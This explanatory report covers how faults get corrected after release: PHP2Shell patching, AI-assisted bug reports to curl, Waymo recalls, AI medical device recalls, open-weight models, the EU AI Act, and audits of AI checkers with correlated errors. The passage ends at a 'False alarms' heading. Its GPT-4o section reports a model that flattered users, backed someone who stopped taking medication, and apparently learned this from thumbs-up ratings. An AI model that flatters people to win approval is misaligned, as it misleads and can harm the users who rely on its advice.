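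Dozens of governments and businesses took websites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Security researchers nicknamed the two faults PHP2Shell.

PHP published the fixes at 13:30 UTC on October 21, half an hour ahead of its revised schedule and about 22 hours after the leak. It urged everyone who runs PHP to update at once and said no other measure gave complete protection, as Barnes reported in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

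### Attacks before and after the release

Somebody may have known about the faults before the leak. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's security team, whose decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the faults on October 17. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several other security companies saw attempts before the fixes came out.

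Exploitation attempts rose quickly after the release, but most seem to have failed. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that dozens of companies had seen thousands of failed attempts. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks reported successful attacks and then retracted the claims.

*CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that the first convincing case of successful exploitation came from decoy servers run by the AI company Perplexity. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by October 26, when CISA added both PHP flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The list also covers failed attempts, so the entry does not show that attackers had broken into any real site.

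Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the faults "widely exploited" in November. The phrase links to an October 26 story about the first successful exploitation, which is poor evidence of widespread attacks.

Irei asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle that, because owners who updated quickly or went offline gave attackers fewer targets, and nobody knows how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded. The faults were also exploitable in practice. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) mentions a researcher who took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait. Going offline for a day seems reasonable for a site that holds medical or financial records, but harder to justify for one that only displays opening hours.

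### How long installation took

The security company Censys counted 42 million PHP services reachable from the internet. Owners patched more than 10 million of them, about a quarter, in the six days to October 27.

| Event | Time from release of the fixes |
|---|---|
| Earliest known attempt to exploit the faults | 4 days before |
| Leak of the CVE numbers | 22 hours before |
| About a quarter of PHP services patched | 6 days after |
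| Deadline for US federal agencies to patch | 8 days after |

VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days between the publication of a fault and its exploitation, which gives most owners time to update. In this case, the first attempt came before a patch was available. Even an owner who updated within an hour of the patch's release had been exposed for four days, although the known attempts from that period failed.

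Preparation made patching much faster. Deniz updated more than 300 websites in 24 hours, using an existing list of which servers ran which version of PHP and update software that was already set up. The post promotes the product Deniz used, but CISA also advised starting with an inventory of every system that runs PHP. An owner who has to compile that list during an emergency starts updating later.

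Some sites may never get the fix, so the patched share could level off well short of 100%. The emergency release covered four supported versions of PHP. For three older versions, the project published only minimal source code fixes, which an owner or hosting company would have to build and install. Greig reports that millions of websites run very old versions, and that experts think the owners probably can't update them.

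### How AI changed the reports to curl

The PHP team received a few extremely important reports about these faults, but it also had to sort through many others. Between July 1 and October 14, 2026, it published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that described no vulnerability, duplicated another report or could not be reproduced. If each CVE came from one report, about 12% of the reports it resolved were valid and new. Daubois says a backlog remains.

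curl has experienced two different floods of AI-assisted reports. The first consisted largely of worthless ones. From April 2019 the project had paid rewards for valid reports, a scheme known as a bug bounty. According to posts collected on Stenberg's blog with *The pressure*, it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments. More than 15% of submissions used to be valid, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were.

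Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form asking people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders did little because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

Some AI-assisted bug reports were still useful. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

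The number of reports dropped after the bounty ended, then rose again from around March, when Stenberg noticed that they had become much better. Before mid-year, the project was getting more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October, AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

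| Period | Reports to curl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Under 2 a week in 2024 | Over 15% valid |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week by September | Under 5% valid |
| First half of 2026 | More than 1 a day | 12 confirmed vulnerabilities halfway through one release cycle |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | 13 confirmed and awaiting release by October 24 |

The 2024 rate follows from the later comparison. Stenberg did not publish the share of reports that were valid in 2026 in these posts, so the table can't show exactly how much quality improved. The cause is also hard to isolate. Better models probably account for much of the improvement, but the payments ended shortly before the good reports began to arrive, which removed one reason to send bad ones.

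An accurate report can still describe an ordinary bug rather than a security fault. In late October, curl joined an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. On November 5 it received one email reporting 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Anthropic had rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium. By November 14, the curl team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026*).

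The curl team had confirmed five of 45 findings, or 11%, whereas outside security firms had judged 94% of Anthropic's other findings valid. This may be partly because curl is unusually well tested, and the team may have confirmed more since. But the gap also suggests that security firms and maintainers can mean different things by "valid". A scanner can find a real bug but wrongly report that an attacker could benefit from it, so a maintainer has to examine each case.

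### More work for each good report

Better reports don't necessarily mean less work. A maintainer can close a worthless report after ruling it out, but a real vulnerability needs a patch, research into when the fault first appeared, an advisory, and discussion with the reporter and the rest of the team.

Suppose a project gets 30 reports a month, each report takes two hours to assess, and each valid one needs another 12 hours of work. The total is 78 hours if 5% of the reports are valid and 240 hours if half are. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an improvement in AI can move the overload from reading reports to repairing faults.

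This seems to have happened at curl. On October 9 it had a project-record 24 vulnerabilities waiting for a single release, in a cycle two weeks shorter than usual. In *Daniel's week, October 9, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) describes also adapting the fixes to three older versions so that users of every version could update on the same day. He had already written in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days on security reports and might soon have to reduce his hours.

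Since October 26, the project has asked people to report faults of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them and write the fix. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were in that group. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that overload was the only reason for the change and that the key maintainers were close to their limit.

Reporting minor faults publicly gives up some of the protection of private reporting, because attackers can read about a fault before curl releases a fix. The tradeoff may be sensible if faults would otherwise wait in a private queue that only a few people can see. The project received more than 50 public reports in the first few weeks, and by November 14 it had 18 CVEs pending for its next release.

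Researchers who find faults can also help repair them. The security company Aisle used AI tools to examine curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports that Aisle's employees also contributed several dozen changes to the code. He attributes curl's faster repairs partly to the skilled people at Aisle behind the findings.

Anthropic's figures suggest that repairs elsewhere have kept a fairly steady proportion while the backlog has grown.

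| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults covered | Serious ones only | All reported faults |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 (14%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 455 | 4,458 |

The two columns count different groups, and many of the November reports were recent, so the columns don't show a real decline in the patch rate. But maintainers would have to fix more than 4,000 further faults to clear the list. If users of those projects updated as slowly as PHP's did, only a small share of the reported faults would have disappeared from working systems soon after they were fixed.

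### Patches that don't work

A published fix can contain an error. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), PHP had fixes available on November 19 for seven more critical faults, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Owners who had updated promptly in October therefore had to update again four weeks later.

The leak probably wasn't the main reason, since it brought the October release forward by only a day, after ten weeks of concentrated work. The team had struggled since 2024 to find a safe way to change code that nearly every web request uses, and this kind of code is easy to repair incompletely.

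The PHP project did not treat every new fault as an emergency. On October 23 it warned of another that could let attackers run code, but only on applications with an unusual configuration. According to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026), the project recommended turning off one feature and held the fix for its next routine release, which came in November. Waiting left the few affected sites exposed for longer but spared everyone else a second rushed update in the same week.

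AI-written changes give maintainers more to review before a release. In October, after a steep rise in AI-assisted submissions of uneven quality, curl lowered its limit on open proposed changes to two per contributor. In *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) suspects that some contributors don't understand the code their AI agent produced. If so, they can't answer a reviewer's questions about it. The limit applies to everyone, so the project doesn't have to work out who used AI.

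A correct patch can also disrupt the system it is installed on, particularly if the owner has little time to test it. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

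The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch faults that AI had found. This is one official explanation for one outage, and it gives no reason to blame patching for the others. It does show that even an agency with considerable security expertise can have trouble patching quickly. Three weeks earlier, the NSA had urged other organisations to disconnect any PHP server they could not update.

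## Recalls of AI products

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, owns every car that runs its driverless software, so it can install a repair across the fleet itself. PHP's developers, by contrast, had to wait for millions of independent owners to update. Makers of medical devices have much less control than Waymo over products already in use, while the developer of an online chatbot has even more.

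### Waymo and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to the way this change affected an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

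Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and detected the first known case through its own monitoring on September 22. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. A media report of the incident prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on October 17. The agency had only that one report, but it considered earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

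Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On October 30 the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and between November 5 and 17 it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, finishing 56 days after the first known incident. It did not decide to call the update a recall until December 2, and filed the report on December 10. Because Waymo had no owners to notify and had already updated every affected vehicle, the recall was mainly a public record of the repair.

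Outsiders were unusually well placed to notice this fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to it, while the Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 violations by late November. Topka (2025) mentions in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, that the district had asked the company to stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off. At least one Austin bus involved in a later incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arm, and few other mistakes by driverless cars are recorded in this way.

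### Violations after the repair

The school district said in a letter that five violations came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were under way (TTNews, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three more incidents after November 17, when every car had it.

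In one later incident, the immediate cause was instead a remote worker's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November update may have worked as intended, but it could not prevent the worker from giving the wrong answer.

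In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. This shows that the violations continued, but the repair may still have reduced their rate. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the five months after it, 60 percent would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to six.

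NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't make this comparison with real figures. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That would be encouraging if true, although a car can commit a violation without getting a citation.

Waymo has had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April 2026 its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes, but on May 18 seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It restricted freeway driving again, began a software update on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered 3,871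 vehicles.

Eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 9. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. By November 30 it had issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo still had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing.

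Installing the fixes has been the easy part of these recalls. Waymo can update its whole fleet in about two weeks, partly because it owns the cars, and it can switch off freeway driving before anyone knows how to fix the fault. Finding every way a car might misjudge a bus or a row of traffic cones takes much longer, and owning the cars helps less with that.

### AI-enabled medical devices

A medical device recall often means correcting the device on site rather than returning it. The maker typically writes to hospitals and other customers, who have to find the affected units and install an update or arrange a repair.

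Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) recall records as of November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single problem could produce several events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

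Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route lets a maker show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one and does not require prospective testing on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

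*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) gives weaker support for the link between recalls and validation. The study followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

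That gap shrank considerably once the researchers accounted for other differences. They estimated that a typical device with no other warning signs had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. Where information about a study was missing, the risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 included 1, which means no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability.

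Physical parts may explain some of the original gap. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable, a problem unrelated to its AI. Testing devices on patients before sale is still worthwhile, but these two studies don't establish how many recalls it would prevent.

Both studies also stop in 2024, and the number of devices has grown since. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025, only 34 of which were linked to registered prospective trials.

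Repairs appear to take far longer than at Waymo. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events (59.3%) were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. An open recall can include many repaired units, because the FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied with the maker's efforts. But a hospital that has not acted on the maker's letter may still be using the faulty version.

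Recall counts also miss some corrections. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software version updates. Lee and colleagues left out updates that the makers had not labelled as recalls. Many updates presumably add features or fix trivial bugs, but if a maker repairs a diagnostic error in a routine update, the repair does not appear in the recall figures.

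### Why device reports rarely identify an AI error

The FDA learns about many faults through reports to a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of them concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

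None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not make clear whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model can work well at one hospital and badly at another whose patients differ from those in its training data. Investigators can't check for this without knowing where an error happened.

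The form's categories also fit AI tools poorly. The FDA designed the system for hardware, and it sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. An AI tool can become less accurate because the patients have changed, or do worse for one ethnic group than another, while the software runs as designed, and a doctor may not think of either problem as a malfunction.

A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a tool is expected to miss 5 of every 100 tumours, but misses 10 with a new scanner. Each miss looks like an expected error, so only someone who compares results across many patients would notice the change. A doctor who relied on the tool may not learn about a missed tumour until much later.

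Even when a patient is harmed, it can be hard to tell whether the AI was responsible. The cause might be the sensor, the way a nurse used the device, the patient's illness or a doctor's decision to trust the result. The database contained reports of two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor. Each report either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no indication that the device was involved.

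Researchers have difficulty finding the relevant reports. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, the standard naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen many records by hand. A low number of reported AI errors is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare. In August 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper to gather views on post-release monitoring of devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

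### The GPT-4o reversal

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users. OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. Users soon posted examples online, including praise for absurd business ideas and support for a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

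OpenAI explained in a blog post on May 2 how the update had passed its checks. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. It also thought one cause of the flattery might be a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

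Late on April 27, OpenAI reduced the flattery without retraining the model by changing the instructions it receives with every conversation. On April 28 the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users had noticed the problem within a weekend, after the company's tests missed it, and OpenAI had replaced the model within four days of the full release.

The reversal could not change the advice that people had already received from ChatGPT, or undo any decision they had made after talking to it, such as quitting a job or confronting a relative. Unlike a newspaper correction, which at least names the false statement, OpenAI's public explanation did not tell individual users which of their old answers to distrust.

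Also, restoring the old version probably did not remove all the flattery. Before the reversal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which suggests that the problem began before the latest one. A developer can restore an earlier version quickly because it already has it, but any faults in that version come back too.

### One update for every copy

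ChatGPT normally runs on servers that OpenAI controls. A user's phone sends questions and displays the answers, so once OpenAI replaces the model on its servers, every user gets the new version with their next question. Each Waymo car carries its own copy of the driving software, but Waymo can replace every copy over a network, which a publisher can't do with printed newspapers.

| | Waymo school bus recall | AI-enabled medical devices | GPT-4o reversal |
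|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the copies | Waymo | Mostly hospitals and other customers | OpenAI |
| Who has to act | Waymo | The maker and each customer | OpenAI |
| Speed of repair | 56 days after the first known incident | 59.3% of recall events unresolved in November 2024 | About four days after full release |
| What remained | Further violations, some with other causes | Units not yet repaired | Advice already given |

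The same control can spread a single mistake to every copy of a product at once. Waymo's August release put a fault in following the rules about school buses into thousands of cars, while a human driver who misunderstands those rules endangers the children on one route. Similarly, a reporter who misquotes a politician doesn't cause other reporters to make the same mistake.

Developers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first. This works best for faults that appear often. Waymo's 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. At that rate, a trial on 1% of the fleet, covering 20,000 miles a week, would on average have taken more than a year to produce one citation. Waymo's own monitoring might have caught the problem sooner, since not every violation leads to a citation, but a trial of a few weeks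 could easily have missed it.

The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was common enough for a small trial to reveal. OpenAI's trial missed it because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattering answers more. A longer trial with the same measure might have made the update look even better.

### Models that nobody can call back

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, modify it and pass it on. If the developer later discovers a serious fault, it can delete its download page, warn users and release a better version, but it can't change or count the copies people already have.

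In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and removed it soon afterwards because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model, and copies reappeared online. Microsoft could not have recalled those copies if the model had turned out to be dangerous.

Open weights have one advantage, because a bad update can't spread to existing copies automatically. A hospital that has tested one version can keep using it until it has tested the next. But its staff have to follow the developer's warnings and install repairs themselves. Someone who wants to misuse a fault, such as a weak safeguard against dangerous requests, has no reason to install the repair.

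### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many kinds of task. The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has identified.

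The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the model poses systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers) and the provider offers to address the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding instead of making a request.

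The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled, but does not separately define the recall of a model. For a model on the provider's own servers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off users in the EU, including businesses that have built products on it. The provider of an open-weight model could stop offering downloads and ask people to delete their copies, but could not make them do so.

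As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will, and the possibility of an order may persuade some providers to act voluntarily. Waymo filed its school bus recall while NHTSA was investigating, without an order from the agency. Such a legal power is most useful when a developer disputes the fault or refuses to act, because a willing developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a regulator can open a case, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o.

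## What correction rates reveal about remaining errors

A recall repairs a fault that someone has already found, so the number of recalls can't show how many faults remain, which only an audit can do. The table gives coverage, the share of flawed items that have been corrected, wherever an audit allows us to calculate it.

| Case | Released | Corrected | What an audit found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
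| Ten US newspapers, early 2000s | About 2,500 stories | 23 | 1,220 with factual errors | 1.9% |
| CNET's AI-written articles | 77 | 1 after an outside complaint | 41 that needed correcting | 2.4% |
| Paper-mill articles | Unknown | 8,589 of 29,956 suspects | No audit | Unknown |
| Papers with invented references | 2.47 million papers checked | About 45 | 2,810 affected papers | 1.6% at most |
| OpenAI's mathematics | 722 manuscripts | 3 withdrawn, 14 revised | No audit | Unknown |
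| Court filings with invented citations | Roughly 200 million filings | 2,184 known decisions | No audit | Unknown |
| US vulnerability database, spring 2026 | 13,441 new entries | 6,759 analysed | No audit | Unknown |
| Open-source faults found by Anthropic | Unknown | 629 of 5,087 reported | No audit | Unknown |
| AI-enabled medical devices | 950 devices | 60 recalled | No audit | Unknown |
| Waymo's school bus fault | 3,067 vehicles | All updated | No audit | Unknown |

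The three known figures are close together, but probably by coincidence, since they cover different errors and periods. Some items in the "corrected" column, such as court decisions and analysed database entries, are only rough equivalents of corrections.

### Coverage before and after an audit

In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) measured coverage before and after telling journals what was wrong. They had set out to review treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet none had worked in patients. The team became suspicious, abandoned the review and instead checked the images in all 608 articles, by eye and with software that finds duplicates.

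The team found problems in 243 articles (40%). Nearly all had image problems, typically the same picture presented as the result of different experiments. Without prompting from the team, journals had corrected nine of the articles and retracted three, a coverage of 4.9%. The team then reported its findings to the journals and on PubPeer. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected another 46 articles and retracted 16 more, raising coverage to 30%.

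The main weakness therefore shifted after the audit from detecting errors to acting on them. The team was the first to flag 231 of the articles. In response, journals corrected or retracted a number equal to about 27% of that total within two years of the earliest reports. Nine of the 55 corrected articles still had problems or had new ones, so the 30% is slightly too high.

The team audited this field because something already looked wrong, so it is not typical of medical research. The count of 243 is also a minimum, because the software missed some duplicates that people spotted, and nobody can match two photographs of the same tissue if they show different parts of it. Even an audit that covers every article can miss errors, and there are three common ways to estimate how many.

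### Random samples

An auditor who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a share *p* of all items contain an error, the chance of finding none in 300 items is

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

If 1% of items contain errors, an auditor who checks 300 items has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives the approximate 95% limit.

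Even if an audited sample contains no errors, a publisher with 10,000 articles could have almost 100 flawed ones. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 items and find no errors. This makes it hard to rule out rare but dangerous faults by sampling.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. An auditor who notices half of them can conclude only that the rate is below 2%. A larger sample doesn't help with kinds of error the auditor can't recognise. If a publisher switches AI models after the audit, the result may not apply to its new articles.

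### Two independent checkers

Two people who search the same material separately can estimate what both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 60, or a third. If that checker also found a third of all the errors, the total is

*60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150*

Together they found 90 different errors, so about 60 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking animals one day and counting how many of them turn up again on another.

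The method badly underestimates the total if there are many errors that neither checker can recognise. Suppose the material also contains 100 such errors. The checkers' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 150, but the true total is 250 and 160 errors remain instead of 60. Adding a third checker with the same training might only increase confidence in the wrong estimate.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If one checker concentrates on equations and the other on references, their lists will hardly overlap even when few errors remain. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If ten of the unshared findings on each list are wrong, the estimate should be 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100, and only 30 errors remain undetected.

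The second checker also has to search the whole text, not just review the first one's findings. In Bianchi and colleagues' audit of machine-learning papers, an AI checker and human reviewers separately judged which of 263 confirmed mistakes were serious. The AI chose 76 and the people chose 86, with 62 in common. The people had looked only at mistakes the AI had already found, so the total of about 105 that these figures would suggest can't account for serious mistakes the AI missed.

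### Mistakes that AI models share

A publisher could easily run two AI models over its archive and compare their findings. The comparison would work only if the models missed different errors, and there is considerable evidence that models often fail on the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share them. Shared mistakes also affect AI checks of AI-written work. In the study, a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it approved wrong answers that it would have given itself.

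Newer models also tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

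Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)*

For these three models, the result is only about 1.4. The team also ran five smaller models with two kinds of instructions each. The resulting ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Combining strong models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, since the two groups shared few errors, but it didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

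Suppose two checkers each miss 8% of 1,000 errors, and their misses overlap to the same degree as those of the three models. Each finds 920 errors, with 889 on both lists, so the two-checker method gives an estimated total of 952. Together they have found 951, so the estimate leaves one error remaining, when about 49 actually remain. This is only an illustration, because choosing between two responses is a different task from searching a paper for mistakes, but it shows how misleading close agreement can be.

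Adding more models may not solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on so few problems, but comparing pairs can still mislead.

Suppose three checkers each miss 50 of 100 errors, and any two of them miss 25 of the same errors. If all three miss the same 25, those 25 remain unseen. If each pair shares a different 25, every error is found by at least one checker. The figures for individual checkers and pairs are identical in both cases, so they don't determine how many errors remain unseen.

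A majority vote among models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting, where the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

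Some pairs of models are much less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's results across 62 tasks, but an average correlation of 0.90 among a group of other models. A publisher therefore has to check whether two models are independent by testing them on errors like the ones it is looking for.

### Planted errors

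One way to run that test is to add known errors to a text and measure the share a checker finds, which estimates its detection probability. Bianchi and colleagues put 90 mistakes into copies of five papers that members of the team had helped write, and their checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

This makes it possible to estimate how many mistakes the checker left behind in the 2,500 published papers. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper, and people confirmed 83.2% of the flags they reviewed. If both rates hold throughout, the true average is

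*4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper*

The checker would have found about 3.9 of these and missed 2.6. But if real mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones and the checker finds only 30% of the real ones, the average is about 13 per paper. This estimate depends heavily on how closely the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows that the probability of detecting an error depends on the tester's choice of errors as well as on the software. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the AI systems found his first set too easily. He made the test harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting false statements. On the harder version, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

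Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, so they did not all miss the same ones. The research on shared mistakes might suggest a lower total. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and any data they excluded, and no system flagged its absence. A missing sentence leaves nothing on the page for a reader to notice, and the same is probably true of many real problems, such as an unreported experiment.

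### False alarms

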